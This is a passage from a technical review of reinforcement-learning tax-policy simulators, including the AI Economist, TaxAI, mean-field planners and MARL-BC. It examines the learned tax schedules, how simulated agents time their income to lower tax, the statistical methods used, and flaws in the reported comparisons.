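Weak evidence suggests that year-to-year changes in tax rates matter. For their experiments with people, Zheng and colleagues took a fixed schedule from the 2020 planners and also tested it on the simulated agents. They describe its results as "competitive" with the Saez tax, but say that the planner with changing rates substantially outperformed the Saez tax. The comparison is not clean, because they chose the fixed schedule partly for how well it would transfer to people.

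In 2020, the team also tried two simpler alternatives but left them out of the main comparison. A planner that computed tax rates as a weighted sum of its observations did much worse than the US schedule and the Saez tax. Full redistribution made incomes nearly equal but output very low. Neither is a strong baseline. Rawat reports that in TaxAI, a larger tax simulator, learned planners achieved higher welfare than two numerical methods: a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, and a planner based on dynamic programming.

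Learned planners should also be compared with a tax on the goal that tax was designed for. Rawat describes another learned planner in the same simulator that achieved four times the output per person of the Saez tax. But the Saez formula is designed to trade some output for more equal incomes, so higher output alone does not show that the planner makes better trade-offs. In the one-step economy, output would be highest with no tax at all.

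### Seeds and significance tests

Training involves chance, so one tax system can look better than another in a single run by luck. Zheng and colleagues ran each tax system with ten random seeds in the Open-Quadrant worlds and five in the Split-World ones. They averaged welfare over the last 3,000 episodes of each run, then compared the tax systems using a two-sample t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large relative to the variation between runs.

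Counting runs rather than episodes is right. All 3,000 episodes come from the same trained networks, so they give almost no evidence about whether another training run would have reached a different result.

The tests compare the planner with three rival policies in six worlds under two objectives, for a total of 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance even if the planner were no better than its rivals. The planner was significantly better in 35, so chance cannot explain the overall pattern. The exception was a comparison with the US schedule in one of the Split-World versions.

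The search for the Saez elasticity used only three seeds per value. With so few runs, a value can score best by chance, and the main comparison would then use a suboptimal setting for the Saez tax. More seeds for the most promising values would reduce this risk.

Significance tests also cannot detect an error that affects every run. Rawat points out that Zheng and colleagues did not test whether training from a different starting point would change the result. Their seeds vary chance events, but every run begins with agents that have learned to work without taxes. Starting some runs with agents trained under high taxes would be a useful check.

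Running more seeds takes a lot of computation, and Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance*, studied how to learn more from the same number. Researchers usually treat the runs of two tax systems as unrelated. In a paired design, they run both systems with the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. Suppose one system scores 100, 140 and 180 on three seeds, and the other scores 104, 145 and 183. The scores vary so much between seeds that the average gain of 4 looks like noise, but the second system scores higher on every seed, by 4, 5 and 3.

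The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation ρ between the two systems' results across seeds. If both systems' results have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, 20 paired runs are as informative as 200 unpaired ones.

Sharma tested this in an extended version of TaxAI with 100 households, comparing a learned tax system with one that could also pay a universal basic income. With 22 seeds and two runs per seed, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For planners that aimed at both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to +0.018 without it, so without pairing we could not tell from the same runs whether inequality had fallen.

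The correlations may be high because training settles into one of a few tax regimes, depending largely on the seed. That would also be a reason to look at individual runs, since an average across regimes may not match any of them.

Pairing makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative. If the correlation is zero, Sharma considers pairing equivalent to the ordinary design, but with few seeds it still widens the confidence interval slightly, because a paired t-test has fewer independent observations from which to estimate the variation. The interval would typically be about 20% wider with five seeds per system and about 8% wider with ten.

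The AI Economist seems well suited to pairing runs by seed. In 2020, the first phase of training produced one set of agents per seed, so runs of different tax systems with the same seed could share a starting point. The resulting correlation between their outcomes may have faded over hundreds of millions of further steps, but the team could measure it from the finished runs. If it is still positive, the ordinary t-tests were too cautious, and a paired test could detect smaller differences between tax systems without new training.

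## Reading the learned tax schedules

In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner's taxes produced higher welfare than the Saez tax in all six worlds and under both objectives, but the size of the lead varied a lot. For Open-Quadrant, the map where agents can reach every area, Zheng and colleagues report these gains:

| Number of agents | Gain in inverse-income-weighted utility | Gain in equality times productivity |
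|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

In Split-World, where water keeps some agents away from the wood, the planner beat the free market and the Saez tax in all four versions and the US schedule in three. In the other version, where the two agents of middling skill lived in the half with wood, the planner's lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was too small to distinguish from chance. With only five runs per tax system, the test could have missed a modest lead.

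The two columns of percentages are not comparable because utility is the value of an agent's coins minus a penalty for its labour. If the coins are worth 100 and the penalty is 60, a 5% rise in the value of the coins raises utility from 40 to 45, or 12.5%.

In the 2020 experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered output by 11% compared with a free market with no taxes. Its score, equality multiplied by output, was therefore about 31% higher than the free market's. Since the planner also scored 16% higher than the Saez tax, the Saez tax must have scored about 13% higher than the free market.

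In a follow-up from the same company, *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained planners in the same four-agent game and found a much smaller lead. On equality times productivity, the planner scored 386, about 1% more than the Saez tax at 381. The US schedule scored 335 and the free market 326. The experiments differ in several ways. Zhao and colleagues trained for less than half as many episodes as the 2022 team, and they kept only the best three of nine runs for each tax system, which favours systems whose results vary widely. Even so, the 12% lead is better read as the result of one training set-up than as a general estimate of how much a learned planner adds.

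### High rates in the middle

In the four-agent game of 2022, the planner set its highest marginal rates on yearly incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on incomes of 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. This schedule is neither progressive (marginal rates rise with income, as in the US schedule) nor regressive (marginal rates fall with income, as in the Saez tax in this game).

Zheng and colleagues write that it is "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the learned schedules. The reasoning behind the Saez formula suggests at least a partial explanation for the four-agent game. A marginal rate raises money from everyone above its bracket but discourages only the people inside it from earning more, so high rates do the least harm in a bracket that contains few agents' incomes but lies below those of high earners.

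Suppose four agents earn 30, 30, 100 and 300 coins in a year. The table compares the US schedule with an invented one that has roughly the learned shape. The invented schedule taxes income between 39 and 160 coins at 50% and all other income at 10%. The last two columns include each agent's equal share of the revenue.

| Income | Tax, US | Tax, invented | Rate on next coin, US | Rate on next coin, invented | Final income, US | Final income, invented |
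|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (two agents) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 12% | 10% | 52.9 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 24% | 50% | 108.1 | 95.3 |
| 300 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 35% | 10% | 246.0 | 251.3 |

The builder with 300 coins pays almost the same tax under both schedules but has a much stronger reason to earn more under the invented one. The two gatherers also end up slightly better off. The agent with 100 coins is worse off, because it pays nearly twice as much tax and faces a 50% rate on its next coin. Even if nobody changes their behaviour, equality times productivity is higher under the invented schedule, at 253 compared with 249 under the US one. This score would rise further if the builder worked more, and fall if the agent with 100 coins worked less.

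Incomes in the game fit this explanation reasonably well. In the retrained example from the *aie train* project, the two gatherers earned around 21 and 28 coins a year, within the low-rate bracket from 9 to 39. Zheng and colleagues found that yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common under the planner than under the other tax systems, while incomes above 510 were 92% less common, so the highest earner also spent more years in a low-rate bracket. A real country has taxpayers at every level of income, so a government could not raise rates in the middle without discouraging many people.

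Some of the learned rates may mean very little. During training, the planner also raised the rate on the first 9 coins. This rate has an effect only in years when some agent earns less than 9 coins. Otherwise, every agent pays the same amount and gets it back when the revenue is shared equally.

The rate on the highest incomes is also hard to interpret. In 2020, the planner taxed income above 510 coins at a higher rate than either the US schedule or the Saez tax, and the team presented this as a main finding. The 2022 paper does not repeat the claim. The planner would have had little evidence for choosing one top rate over another, because so few incomes fell in that bracket by then.

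### Why trade matters

Zheng and colleagues trace the planner's advantage to two changes that help the least skilled agents. These agents earned 9% more from trading than under the other tax systems, and the transfers from the most skilled builder to everyone else were 46% larger. Equality was at least 9% higher. The larger transfers probably matter more. For example, if a gatherer earns 210 coins from sales over an episode, a 9% increase adds 19 coins, while a 46% increase in a transfer of 100 coins adds 46.

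The trade effect is more interesting because the usual theory leaves it out. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues compared agents' behavior under the planner's taxes and under the Saez tax. Under the Saez tax, the gatherers collected less wood and stone, and the best builder spent more time collecting its own. It therefore built less and paid the gatherers less. The planner's taxes kept the builder buying from the gatherers, so part of the redistribution happened through trade before the government collected any tax.

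By 2022, the team could link this effect to a single tax rate, the one on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. Only the best builder paid this rate, but as it rose, the price and number of trades fell, and so did the gatherers' incomes.

The utility formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the builder holds 1,000 coins, gets 22.2 coins per house and pays 4 coins each for wood and stone. Each house then earns 14.2 coins after materials and takes 2.2 units of labour, including placing two orders. Without a tax, those coins add about 2.9 to the builder's utility, so building is worthwhile. With a tax, and counting the rebate in a four-agent economy, building stops being worthwhile once the rate passes about 32%. At 50%, the builder would continue only if the price of materials fell from 4 coins to about 2.5. The gatherers must therefore accept nearly 40% less for their wood and stone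 or lose the sale. Economists use the term "incidence" for who really bears a tax.

Zheng and colleagues' evidence for the trade effect is a correlation. They used tax years from the last episodes of training, in which the planner chose the rates after observing prices and incomes. If the planner tended to raise this rate when trade was already weak, the same correlation could appear without the tax causing it. A cleaner test would fix the other six rates, vary this one and retrain the agents each time.

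Results from another group support the idea, however. In a smaller version of the game, Yang and colleagues found that every agent except the most skilled earned more from trade than it spent on it, whatever the tax. Under their own planner, the two most skilled agents paid much less tax than under the US schedule, and trade was higher. The two least skilled agents paid about the same tax, but their incomes rose both before and after redistribution. Overall equality fell because the skilled agents gained more. Judged on equality alone, this tax system would look worse, although the poorest agents were better off.

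### Moving income between years

The agents also learned to reduce their taxes by varying their income from year to year. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, since agents in the simulation cannot hide income.

Whether gaming pays depends on the shape of the schedule. Suppose an agent will earn 200 coins over two years.

| Schedule | Tax on 100 and 100 | Tax on 200 and 0 |
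|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 50 coins, 10% above | 30 + 30 = 60 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| 10% on the first 50 coins, 50% above | 30 + 30 = 60 | 80 + 0 = 80 |

Under the first schedule, an agent that earns everything in one year pays the high rate on 50 coins instead of 100. Under the second, it gets the low rate in only one year, so it pays more. An agent can shift its income by collecting or buying materials in one year and building with them the next, since only coins count as income.

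The planner's schedule gives high earners a reason to bunch their income into one year. Under the invented schedule from the previous example, a builder who earns 200 coins in each of two years pays about 137 coins in tax. A builder who earns 400 in one year and nothing in the other pays about 88, because the income passes through the high-rate bracket only once. For a gatherer who earns 30 coins a year, bunching would raise the tax from 6 coins to about 14.

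In an example episode from 2020, the most skilled agent alternated between high and low incomes and paid less tax than it would have on a steady income. Agents behaved similarly under the Saez tax but not under the US schedule, where marginal rates rise with income and alternating therefore doesn't reduce tax. This gaming tended to increase with tax revenue under every tax system. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but still collected the most overall.

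Zheng and colleagues' measure of tax gaming may make it look more deliberate than it is. They compare the tax an agent owes with the tax it would owe if it earned its average income every year. Any variation in income, including variation caused by luck or a shortage of wood, reduces the total tax when marginal rates fall with income and increases it when they rise. The measure would therefore show some saving under the Saez tax and none under the US schedule even if agents ignored taxes. Comparing how much incomes vary from year to year under each schedule would better test whether agents had learned to game the tax.

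Gaming is also easier in the simulation than in real life. Agents do not eat or pay rent, so a year without income does them no harm. Many employees could not afford a year without income, and they have little control over when their employer pays them. Business owners and people with large investments have more freedom, so they would be the main ones gaming a real tax with falling rates. The planner cannot easily prevent gaming, because it can only tax each year's income separately. A tax on each agent's total income over the ten years would remove the incentive.

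### Different worlds, different schedules

The planner adapts to the world it is trained in, so its schedule for one world may not suit another. With four agents, Zheng and colleagues found similar schedules for both objectives. With ten agents, the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the objective was equality times productivity.

In Split-World, the planner trained to maximize equality times productivity set lower rates on incomes between 204 and 510 coins than on incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents lived in the half with wood, and higher rates when they did not. One possible reason is that the supply of wood limits how much builders without their own source can earn, so taxing them heavily reduces output less. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they consider the differences evidence that the method is adaptable.

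The learned schedule also depends on the training method. Yang and colleagues' planner, like the 2022 planner, taxed the lowest incomes heavily and the next bracket more lightly. But in one run that began with agents trained without taxes, its schedule came to resemble the US one, with much lower rates between 39 and 84 coins. Zheng and colleagues' planner set its highest rates over a range that includes these incomes.

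Small changes in the agents can also undo a planner's advantage. Zhao and colleagues trained planners on agents with the usual η of 0.23, then tested them on agents with other values. Extra coins lose value faster for agents with a higher η. The scores are equality times productivity.

| Tax system | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 | η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 |
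| US schedule | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 |
| Saez tax | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 |
| Planner trained at 0.23 | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 |
| Planner trained at 0.27 | 603 | 477 | 339 | 137 |
| Planner trained for robustness | 646 | 514 | 375 | 164 |

The planner was trained on agents with a preference parameter of 0.23, where a higher value means agents value extra coins less. It did well when agents valued extra coins more than in training, but at 0.27 it did worse than having no tax. No government knows its citizens' preferences precisely enough to rule out a difference this small. The original game and EconoJax, its faster version, also differ by 0.04 in this parameter.

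A planner trained on agents with η = 0.27 also scored lower than the free market when tested on the same kind of agent, so a mismatch between training and testing cannot explain the result. Since the planner could have matched the free market by setting every tax rate to zero, its training must have gone wrong, perhaps because agents that gain so little from work are easily discouraged while the planner experiments with taxes.

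Zhao and colleagues train the planner against difficult agents, which try to lower social welfare while giving up only a limited amount of their own utility. The planner then has to find taxes that work even when people respond badly. This greatly narrowed the gap with the Saez tax at η = 0.27, where the Saez tax scored 189 and the planner scored 164, compared with 123 without this training. Zhao and colleagues say the result is within the margin of error of the best method for every type of agent, but at η = 0.27 their reported margins of 9 and 1 are too small to account for the difference between 189 and 164. They also used agents with η = 0.27 to choose among their trained planners, so this was not a test on unfamiliar agents.

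The Saez tax has an advantage here because it adapts to any change in incomes, while a planner's network reacts only in ways that worked for the agents it trained with.

### What this means for progressive taxes

These experiments do not show that progressive taxes are worse than other kinds. The Saez tax is regressive in Gather-Trade-Build largely because of the cap on skills. Zheng and colleagues note that the same formula gives progressive rates when incomes follow an uncapped Pareto distribution. In the ten-agent worlds, the progressive US schedule often beat the regressive Saez tax on equality times productivity.

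A schedule with falling marginal rates can still redistribute a lot of money. In the four-agent example, the invented schedule charges the builder only 10% on its next coin, but after redistribution the builder is almost 49 coins worse off and each gatherer almost 27 better off. Most of this redistribution comes from the equal share, which is worth far more to someone who earns 30 coins than to someone who earns 300. Comparing tax systems therefore requires looking at what each person ends up with as well as the marginal rates.

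The results are more informative about how much redistribution reduces output, but only for this economy. The free market always had the highest output and the lowest equality, so taxes did reduce work. The planner's 2020 taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered output by 11%, a trade that many people would accept and some would not. The planner's objective gives no weight to the richest agent's coins, which decides that disagreement in advance. If simulated incomes responded to taxes about as much as real incomes do, instead of several times as much, the same gain in equality would probably reduce output less.

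The finding about trade seems the most likely to apply elsewhere, because it depends on agents buying from one another and not on the exact tax rates. Employers and customers in real economies also pass on part of their taxes. The share they pass on depends on the market, and a four-agent market with a single dominant buyer probably exaggerates it.

### Other forms of government

Other researchers have used the same game to study governments that behave differently. Dizaji's version with iron and three kinds of house, described earlier, was meant to test the scholar Homa Katouzian's theory about Iranian history. According to Katouzian, dry land scattered the population across isolated villages, none of which produced enough to support a local ruling class, but a central state could collect the small surpluses from all of them and rule as it liked.

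Dizaji's planner returned tax revenue only to agents who had earned more than about 70% to 80% of the average income in the previous year, and the size of each payment was partly random. Equality was higher on the map with separate bands of resources than on the even map, mostly because everyone became equally poor, and the worst-off agent did worse there. Dizaji interprets this as support for the idea that geography and institutions together shape prosperity.

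The evidence is thin because Dizaji ran each setting only once and trained for 5,000 episodes, compared with about a million in the original work. The ruler was also less arbitrary than the theory requires. Only the payment rule favoured the rich, while the planner chose tax rates to maximise measures of welfare that treated all agents equally. A planner that tried to enrich itself or its supporters would be a more direct test.

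Later versions let the agents vote. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) arranges governments on a scale from "Full-Libertarian" to "Full-Utilitarian" and lets agents communicate and teach one another. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) uses a similar scale. Each agent ranks the three materials by preference, and under the Full-Libertarian system this ranking determines which materials the agent's own taxes help to produce.

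These labels are loose, since the planner sets compulsory tax rates even in the Full-Libertarian system. The more useful change is in how the government spends tax revenue. In the original game, taxes only move coins between agents, so they can raise output only by changing who works. If taxes pay for more wood, stone or iron, a higher rate can make everyone more productive, and the free market may no longer have the highest output.

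## Adding firms, capital and larger populations

Firms set wages and prices, hire workers and invest in machines, and governments try to influence these decisions through corporate taxes, subsidies and regulation. Gather-Trade-Build has no firms, and nobody in it earns a wage. The closest thing to an employer is a builder who buys wood from a gatherer.

A simulation can show who bears a tax on profits only if its firms can choose how to respond. The owners bear the tax if a firm accepts a smaller profit, customers if it raises prices, workers if it cuts wages, and future workers if it invests less.

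### Ten firms and a hundred workers

*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated economy with 100 people who both work and shop, ten firms that each make a different good, and a planner. The economy is based on the real-business-cycle model, a standard model of how output, work and investment move together over time. Each simulation step is a quarter of a year. Several of the team had worked on the AI Economist at Salesforce.

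| Who decides | What they choose | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Hours of work | 0 to 1,040 per quarter, in steps of 260 |
| Worker | Units of each good to buy | 0 to 10 |
| Firm | Price of its good | 0 to 2,500 coins, in steps of 500 |
| Firm | Hourly wage | 0 to 44 coins, in steps of 11 |
| Planner | Tax on wages and tax on firms | 0 to 100% each, in steps of 20 points |

Workers also choose which firm to work for. A firm's output depends on its capital and the hours its staff work, and firms differ in how much they rely on each. Every firm invests a fixed 10% of its money, so the simulation cannot show firms choosing to invest less because of a tax. The planner pays all revenue back to the workers in equal shares.

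Textbook models usually assume that markets clear, meaning that prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand. Curry and colleagues dropped this assumption and ration goods instead:

units received = units requested × min(1, stock / total units requested)

If 100 people each ask for 3 units and the firm has 120 in stock, each person gets 1.2. A firm can charge too little and run out, or charge too much and have unsold goods.

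Curry and colleagues describe their firm tax as a tax on sales, but their equations apply it to profit. For a firm that sells goods for 100,000 coins and pays 90,000 in wages, a 20% tax on profit is 2,000 coins, while a 20% tax on sales is 20,000, twice the firm's profit. Their equation for total tax revenue also swaps the rates, applying the firm tax to wages and the wage tax to profits.

### Why this economy tends to shut down

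Training is difficult because workers benefit from working only at some combinations of wages, prices and taxes. An hour of work reduces a worker's utility by 0.005, and one unit of any good adds at most 1, so work is worthwhile only if the hourly wage after tax is more than 1/200 of the price of goods. If every firm charges 1,000 coins, a wage of 11 is enough. If they all charge 2,500, the wage must be above 12.5, so at 11 nobody should work. With a 60% tax as well, firms must offer at least 33, and with an 80% tax, no wage they can offer is high enough.

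Untrained firms that try prices and wages at random often leave people with no reason to work. Once people stop working, firms have nothing to sell and learn nothing from changing their prices. To avoid this, Curry and colleagues extended the AI Economist's curricula to three kinds of learner. The workers learn first, with prices and wages fixed. The researchers then gradually widen the range from which the untrained firms pick prices and wages more or less at random, and let the firms learn only afterwards. They repeat the procedure with taxes, so the planner learns last.

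In the "open" version of the economy, firms can also sell to an export market, which buys up to a fixed quantity of each good at whatever price the firm charges, as long as that price is above a minimum. The export market plays the same role as the unlimited demand for houses in Gather-Trade-Build.

Without exports, most training runs still ended with very low wages and almost no work, production or consumption. Higher taxes, wages or prices made no difference because there was hardly any activity to affect. One solution had far more work and much higher welfare, so the economy could function, but few runs reached it.

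With exports, the results were more varied and more sensible. People bought less when prices were higher, and they worked more when wages were higher, though this effect was weaker. Many firms started with high prices and sold abroad, and some cut their prices halfway through and began to sell to the workers. Firms that relied heavily on labour kept prices high and lowered wages towards the end. In the training run the team describes most fully, firms raised prices and cut wages as soon as they started learning, and the workers became worse off.

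### Is it an equilibrium, and are the taxes good?

Curry and colleagues measured exploitability for workers, firms and the planner in turn, as a share of what the agents had gained during the original training. In the worst cases over ten seeds, it was below 3% for workers, 10% for firms and 1% for the planner, and it was usually much smaller.

The team retrained the network that all ten firms share, so the check does not measure what one firm could gain by acting alone. Suppose all ten charge 2,500 coins. A single firm might profit by undercutting the others, but if they all cut prices, they might all lose. Policy researchers need to know whether a single firm could profit this way, because high prices that depend on firms setting prices together may not last under real competition.

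The learned taxes did better than fixed ones, but not consistently. Curry and colleagues report that the best learned result was almost 15% above the best fixed rate, which gave a welfare score of 3,160. The planner's taxes scored between 3,000 and 4,000, depending on which solution the training run had reached. That range runs from 5% below the best fixed rate to 27% above it, so its top doesn't match the reported 15%. The fixed rates ran from 20% to 80%, so the comparison leaves out an economy with no tax.

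The team credits the gain to the planner's ability to change rates from quarter to quarter, but it does not identify a typical tax schedule that a government could examine. Across the learned solutions, there was almost no relation between higher taxes and higher welfare.

In one version, the welfare score favours firms. The planner maximises the workers' total utility plus 0.0025 for each coin of profit. Even at the lowest positive price, a worker's coin buys only 1/500 of a unit, which adds at most 0.002 to utility. If profits enter the formula in coins, as the equations suggest, a coin of profit always counts for more than a coin that a worker spends. This helps explain why profits rose further when the planner began to learn. Curry and colleagues chose the weight to bring profits and utility to a similar scale, but it also determines how much the owners of firms count in the score.

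### Households that save

In Curry's economy the firms do the investing, but in real economies much of the money for investment comes from household savings. *TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator built around household saving. It uses the Bewley–Aiyagari model, in which people's earning power changes at random and they can protect themselves only by saving.

In TaxAI, each household chooses how many hours to work and what share of its money to save. A bank lends the savings to the government and to a firm, which uses them as capital. This firm represents all firms and doesn't learn. It pays wages equal to the value of what the last unit of labour produces, and the model assumes that markets clear. TaxAI therefore models wealth in more detail than Curry's economy but firms in less detail, and it cannot show a firm raising prices to pass on a tax.

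The planner sets a tax on income, a tax on wealth and the share of output that the government spends. Each tax has only two parameters. For an income i, the tax is

T(i) = i − (1 − τ) × i^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

where τ sets the general level and ξ sets how quickly the rate rises. At ξ = 0 this is a flat tax of τ. With both parameters at 0.1, the marginal rate is 10% on an income of 1 unit, 29% on 10 and 43% on 100. The rate can rise or fall steadily with income but cannot peak in the middle, so this planner could not reproduce the schedule that Zheng and colleagues' planner learned. Government spending also works differently. In the paper's equations it uses up output but does not reach households as a payment or add to their utility.

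The households' starting conditions come from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, a US survey of family wealth. The planner sees only the wage and the averages for the richest 10% and the poorest 50%. The preprint *TaxAI* (2023) describes the team's own training method, which starts with no taxes, trains the households, updates the planner against them and then trains the households again.

Mi and colleagues compared seven learning methods with a genetic algorithm and an economy without taxes. Rawat lists the economy without taxes as a dynamic-programming planner, but the original paper does not. The table gives some of the results for 100 households with welfare as the goal. Each simulation runs for 300 years unless the economy breaks down first.

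| Method | Years | Welfare | Output per person | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 1 | 2.9 | 4.3 million | 0.79 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 6.9 | 12 million | 0.54 |
| PPO, each agent learning independently | 163 | 1,036 | 8.4 million | 0.62 |
| HATRPO, a method for agents that differ | 300 | 1,945 | 17 million | 0.52 |
| The team's own method | 293 | 3,722 | 2.8 million | 0.48 |

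Methods trained for the same goal produced very different economies. The economy with the highest welfare had a sixth of the output of HATRPO's, and less than the economy without taxes produced in its single year. At least some of the planners must have set taxes far from the best possible ones. The advice a government got from this simulator would depend mostly on the choice of learning method.

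When the goal was output instead, the richest tenth of households accounted for about 92% of all consumption under a method called MADDPG. The middle group worked about three times as much as the rich and consumed about a seventieth as much.

Mi and colleagues also report "tax evasion", because trained households paid less tax than households that acted at random or used the genetic algorithm's strategy. The trained households paid less because they worked and consumed less. Nothing in the description suggests that they hid income, so "avoidance" would be a better word.

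TaxAI can run with 10,000 households, but only two of the seven learning methods produced results at that size. With ten households, the genetic algorithm achieved five times the output of the best learning method. Learning therefore seems to have its advantage in larger populations, where the genetic algorithm produced no result.

### Replacing the crowd with its distribution

With 1,000 households there are about half a million pairs of households, and no household can keep track of all the others. In TaxAI, other households' choices affect a household only through totals, such as the amount of capital, which determine wages and interest. A mean-field method therefore replaces the individual households with their distribution, meaning the share of households in each situation that take each action.

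*Learning Macroeconomic Policies through Dynamic Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (2024), again with Mi as first author, applies this idea to the planner's problem. Rawat describes how the training alternates:

1. Hold the planner's strategy fixed and train one representative household until it responds nearly as well as possible to the taxes and the current distribution.
2. Recompute the distribution that results if everyone behaves this way.
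3. Hold the households fixed and improve the planner's strategy against that distribution.

At the solution, households respond to the same distribution that their behaviour produces. Computation grows in proportion to the number of households rather than the number of pairs of households. However, the method assumes that no single household noticeably affects the others, which is reasonable for a country but would be wrong for Gather-Trade-Build, where one builder buys most of the wood.

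Mi and colleagues had already run most of their methods with 1,000 households, the size Rawat presents as a tenfold increase over TaxAI. Rawat's newer contribution is a planner that explicitly anticipates how a large population will respond. In ablation tests, removing either the leader-follower structure or the distribution made the results worse or the training less stable.

### Four times the Saez tax, nineteen times the US schedule

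With 100 households, the planner reportedly raises output per person almost fourfold over the Saez tax and nineteenfold over the US federal schedule. These ratios mean little, given the results for the two rival taxes.

| Tax | Households | Output per person | Welfare | Income Gini | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez | 100 | 2.34 trillion | 74 | 0.21 | 300 |
| US federal | 100 | 488 billion | 94 | 0.40 | 290 |
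| Saez | 1,000 | 635 billion | 499 | 0.68 | 101 |
| US federal | 1,000 | 141,000 | 351 | 0.89 | 1 |

Four times the Saez figure would be about 9 trillion per person. If the unit is the dollar, as in the survey that TaxAI uses for starting wealth, each person would produce almost a third of annual US output. The only believable number in the table, 141,000, comes from an economy that broke down after one year.

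The ratios also depend heavily on the number of households. The Saez tax yields about five times the output of the US schedule with 100 households and 4.5 million times the output with 1,000. The second ratio is implausible for a real economy, which is a reason to doubt the fourfold and nineteenfold figures from the same simulator.

The length of the simulation also inflates differences. A fourfold gap that built up steadily over 300 years would take annual growth only about 0.5 percentage points higher, and a nineteenfold gap about one point higher. Those would still be remarkable effects for a tax reform, but a small error in how the model treats saving could produce them just as easily.

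The planner was also trained to maximise output, which is not the goal of the Saez formula. With 100 households, its economy was less equal than the one under the Saez tax. In the same table, the US schedule has a fifth of the Saez tax's output but higher welfare, so ranking policies by output can reverse their ranking by welfare. The Saez formula also doesn't cover wealth taxes or public spending, so a planner with TaxAI's controls has more policy tools.

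The experiment shows that the mean-field planner raises output much more than these baselines in this simulator. As with the AI Economist, a fairer test would include a simple search with the same policy tools and objective. It would also check beforehand that the simulated economy produces plausible incomes under existing taxes, and report output as a growth rate.

### Recovering textbook models

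MARL-BC, a framework for simulating business cycles, was built for checks of this kind. Three researchers linked to the Bank of Italy introduced it in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) and designed it so that well-known economic models are special cases. JaxMARL-BC is a much faster program of the same type.

With a single household, MARL-BC becomes the textbook real-business-cycle model. If capital wears out completely in each period, the best strategy can be derived exactly. With the team's parameters, it is to consume 65.8% of wealth each period, and the trained household settled near this value after roughly 10,000 steps. The printed formula for the best amount of work seems to swap the shares of capital and labour, giving 15.5% of available time instead of 16.3%, so anyone repeating the test should derive it again. When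 capital wears out by only 2.5% per period, there is no exact formula, but the household matched the solution from Dynare, the software that economists normally use, including its response to a sudden change in productivity.

With 20 identical households that randomly lose and find jobs, MARL-BC approximates the Krusell–Smith model, a standard model of how inequality and business cycles interact. Poor households learned to spend a much larger share of their wealth than rich ones, as in the original. But the Gini index of wealth was 0.18, compared with 0.25 in the original. Gabriele and colleagues call this "relatively close", though it is more than a quarter lower. With less inequality to reduce, a planner that cared about equality would have a noticeably easier problem in MARL-BC.

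They then gave households different returns on their capital, which raised the Gini index to as much as 0.61. Households with the lowest returns learned to spend almost everything they had. The team notes that this behaviour emerged from learning, whereas modellers often write it in by hand. However, the low-return group earned nothing on its savings, which also lost 2.5% of their value each period, so it had little reason to save much.

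MARL-BC has no planner, and its single firm does not learn. It is useful for policy work because its economies last hundreds of steps and have known answers. The AI Economist had nothing like this between its one-step economy and Gather-Trade-Build. The MARL-BC results also raise a doubt about PPO, the learning method used in the AI Economist. PPO needed many more steps than the other methods in single-household tests, and it often reached lower rewards in larger populations. The largest run had 529 households and took about two hours on one ordinary processor.

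### Governments that compete

All the planners so far govern a closed country or one with a passive export market. A real government that raises taxes on capital may see the capital leave. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, connected several TaxAI-like economies, each with its own planner and 100 households. Capital moves between them by a fixed rule:

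capital gained = −φ × (own capital tax − average capital tax) × own capital

At full mobility (φ = 1), if two equally large countries tax capital at 20% and 30%, the one with the higher rate loses 5% of its capital to the other. Guo and colleagues start training with φ near zero and raise it gradually, so that each planner first learns to govern its own households.

With two countries, their method produced 4.1% more output than independent PPO. The income and wealth Gini indices were about 5% lower (just over one point each), but household consumption was also 4.8% lower. Two other standard methods reached almost the same output. With five countries, their method had the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods, but also the lowest output.

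The planners' objective helps explain this pattern. Each planner maximises log(output) × (1 − Gini), and the logarithm gives output very little weight. At an output of 5.4 million and a Gini index of 0.25, cutting the index by 0.01 is worth as much as raising output by 23%. If output were measured in thousands, the same cut would be worth only a 12% increase. The choice of unit therefore unintentionally changes how much weight the planners give to equality.

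The capital tax results are also puzzling. The trained planners kept the tax well above the minimum, and the average setting was higher with five countries than with two. Economists expect competition between governments for capital to push such taxes down. In the paper's equations, the tax brings in no revenue and only drives capital away, so planners should have little reason to use it. Either the planners had not learned how to set the tax, or something in the program differs from the equations. Guo and colleagues don't measure exploitability, which would help to tell these apart.

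The 20 random seeds in the comparison vary only the evaluation, not the training. The simulator also ends an economy if its income Gini rises above 0.469 after the first 20 years, although official estimates for the United States are about that high.

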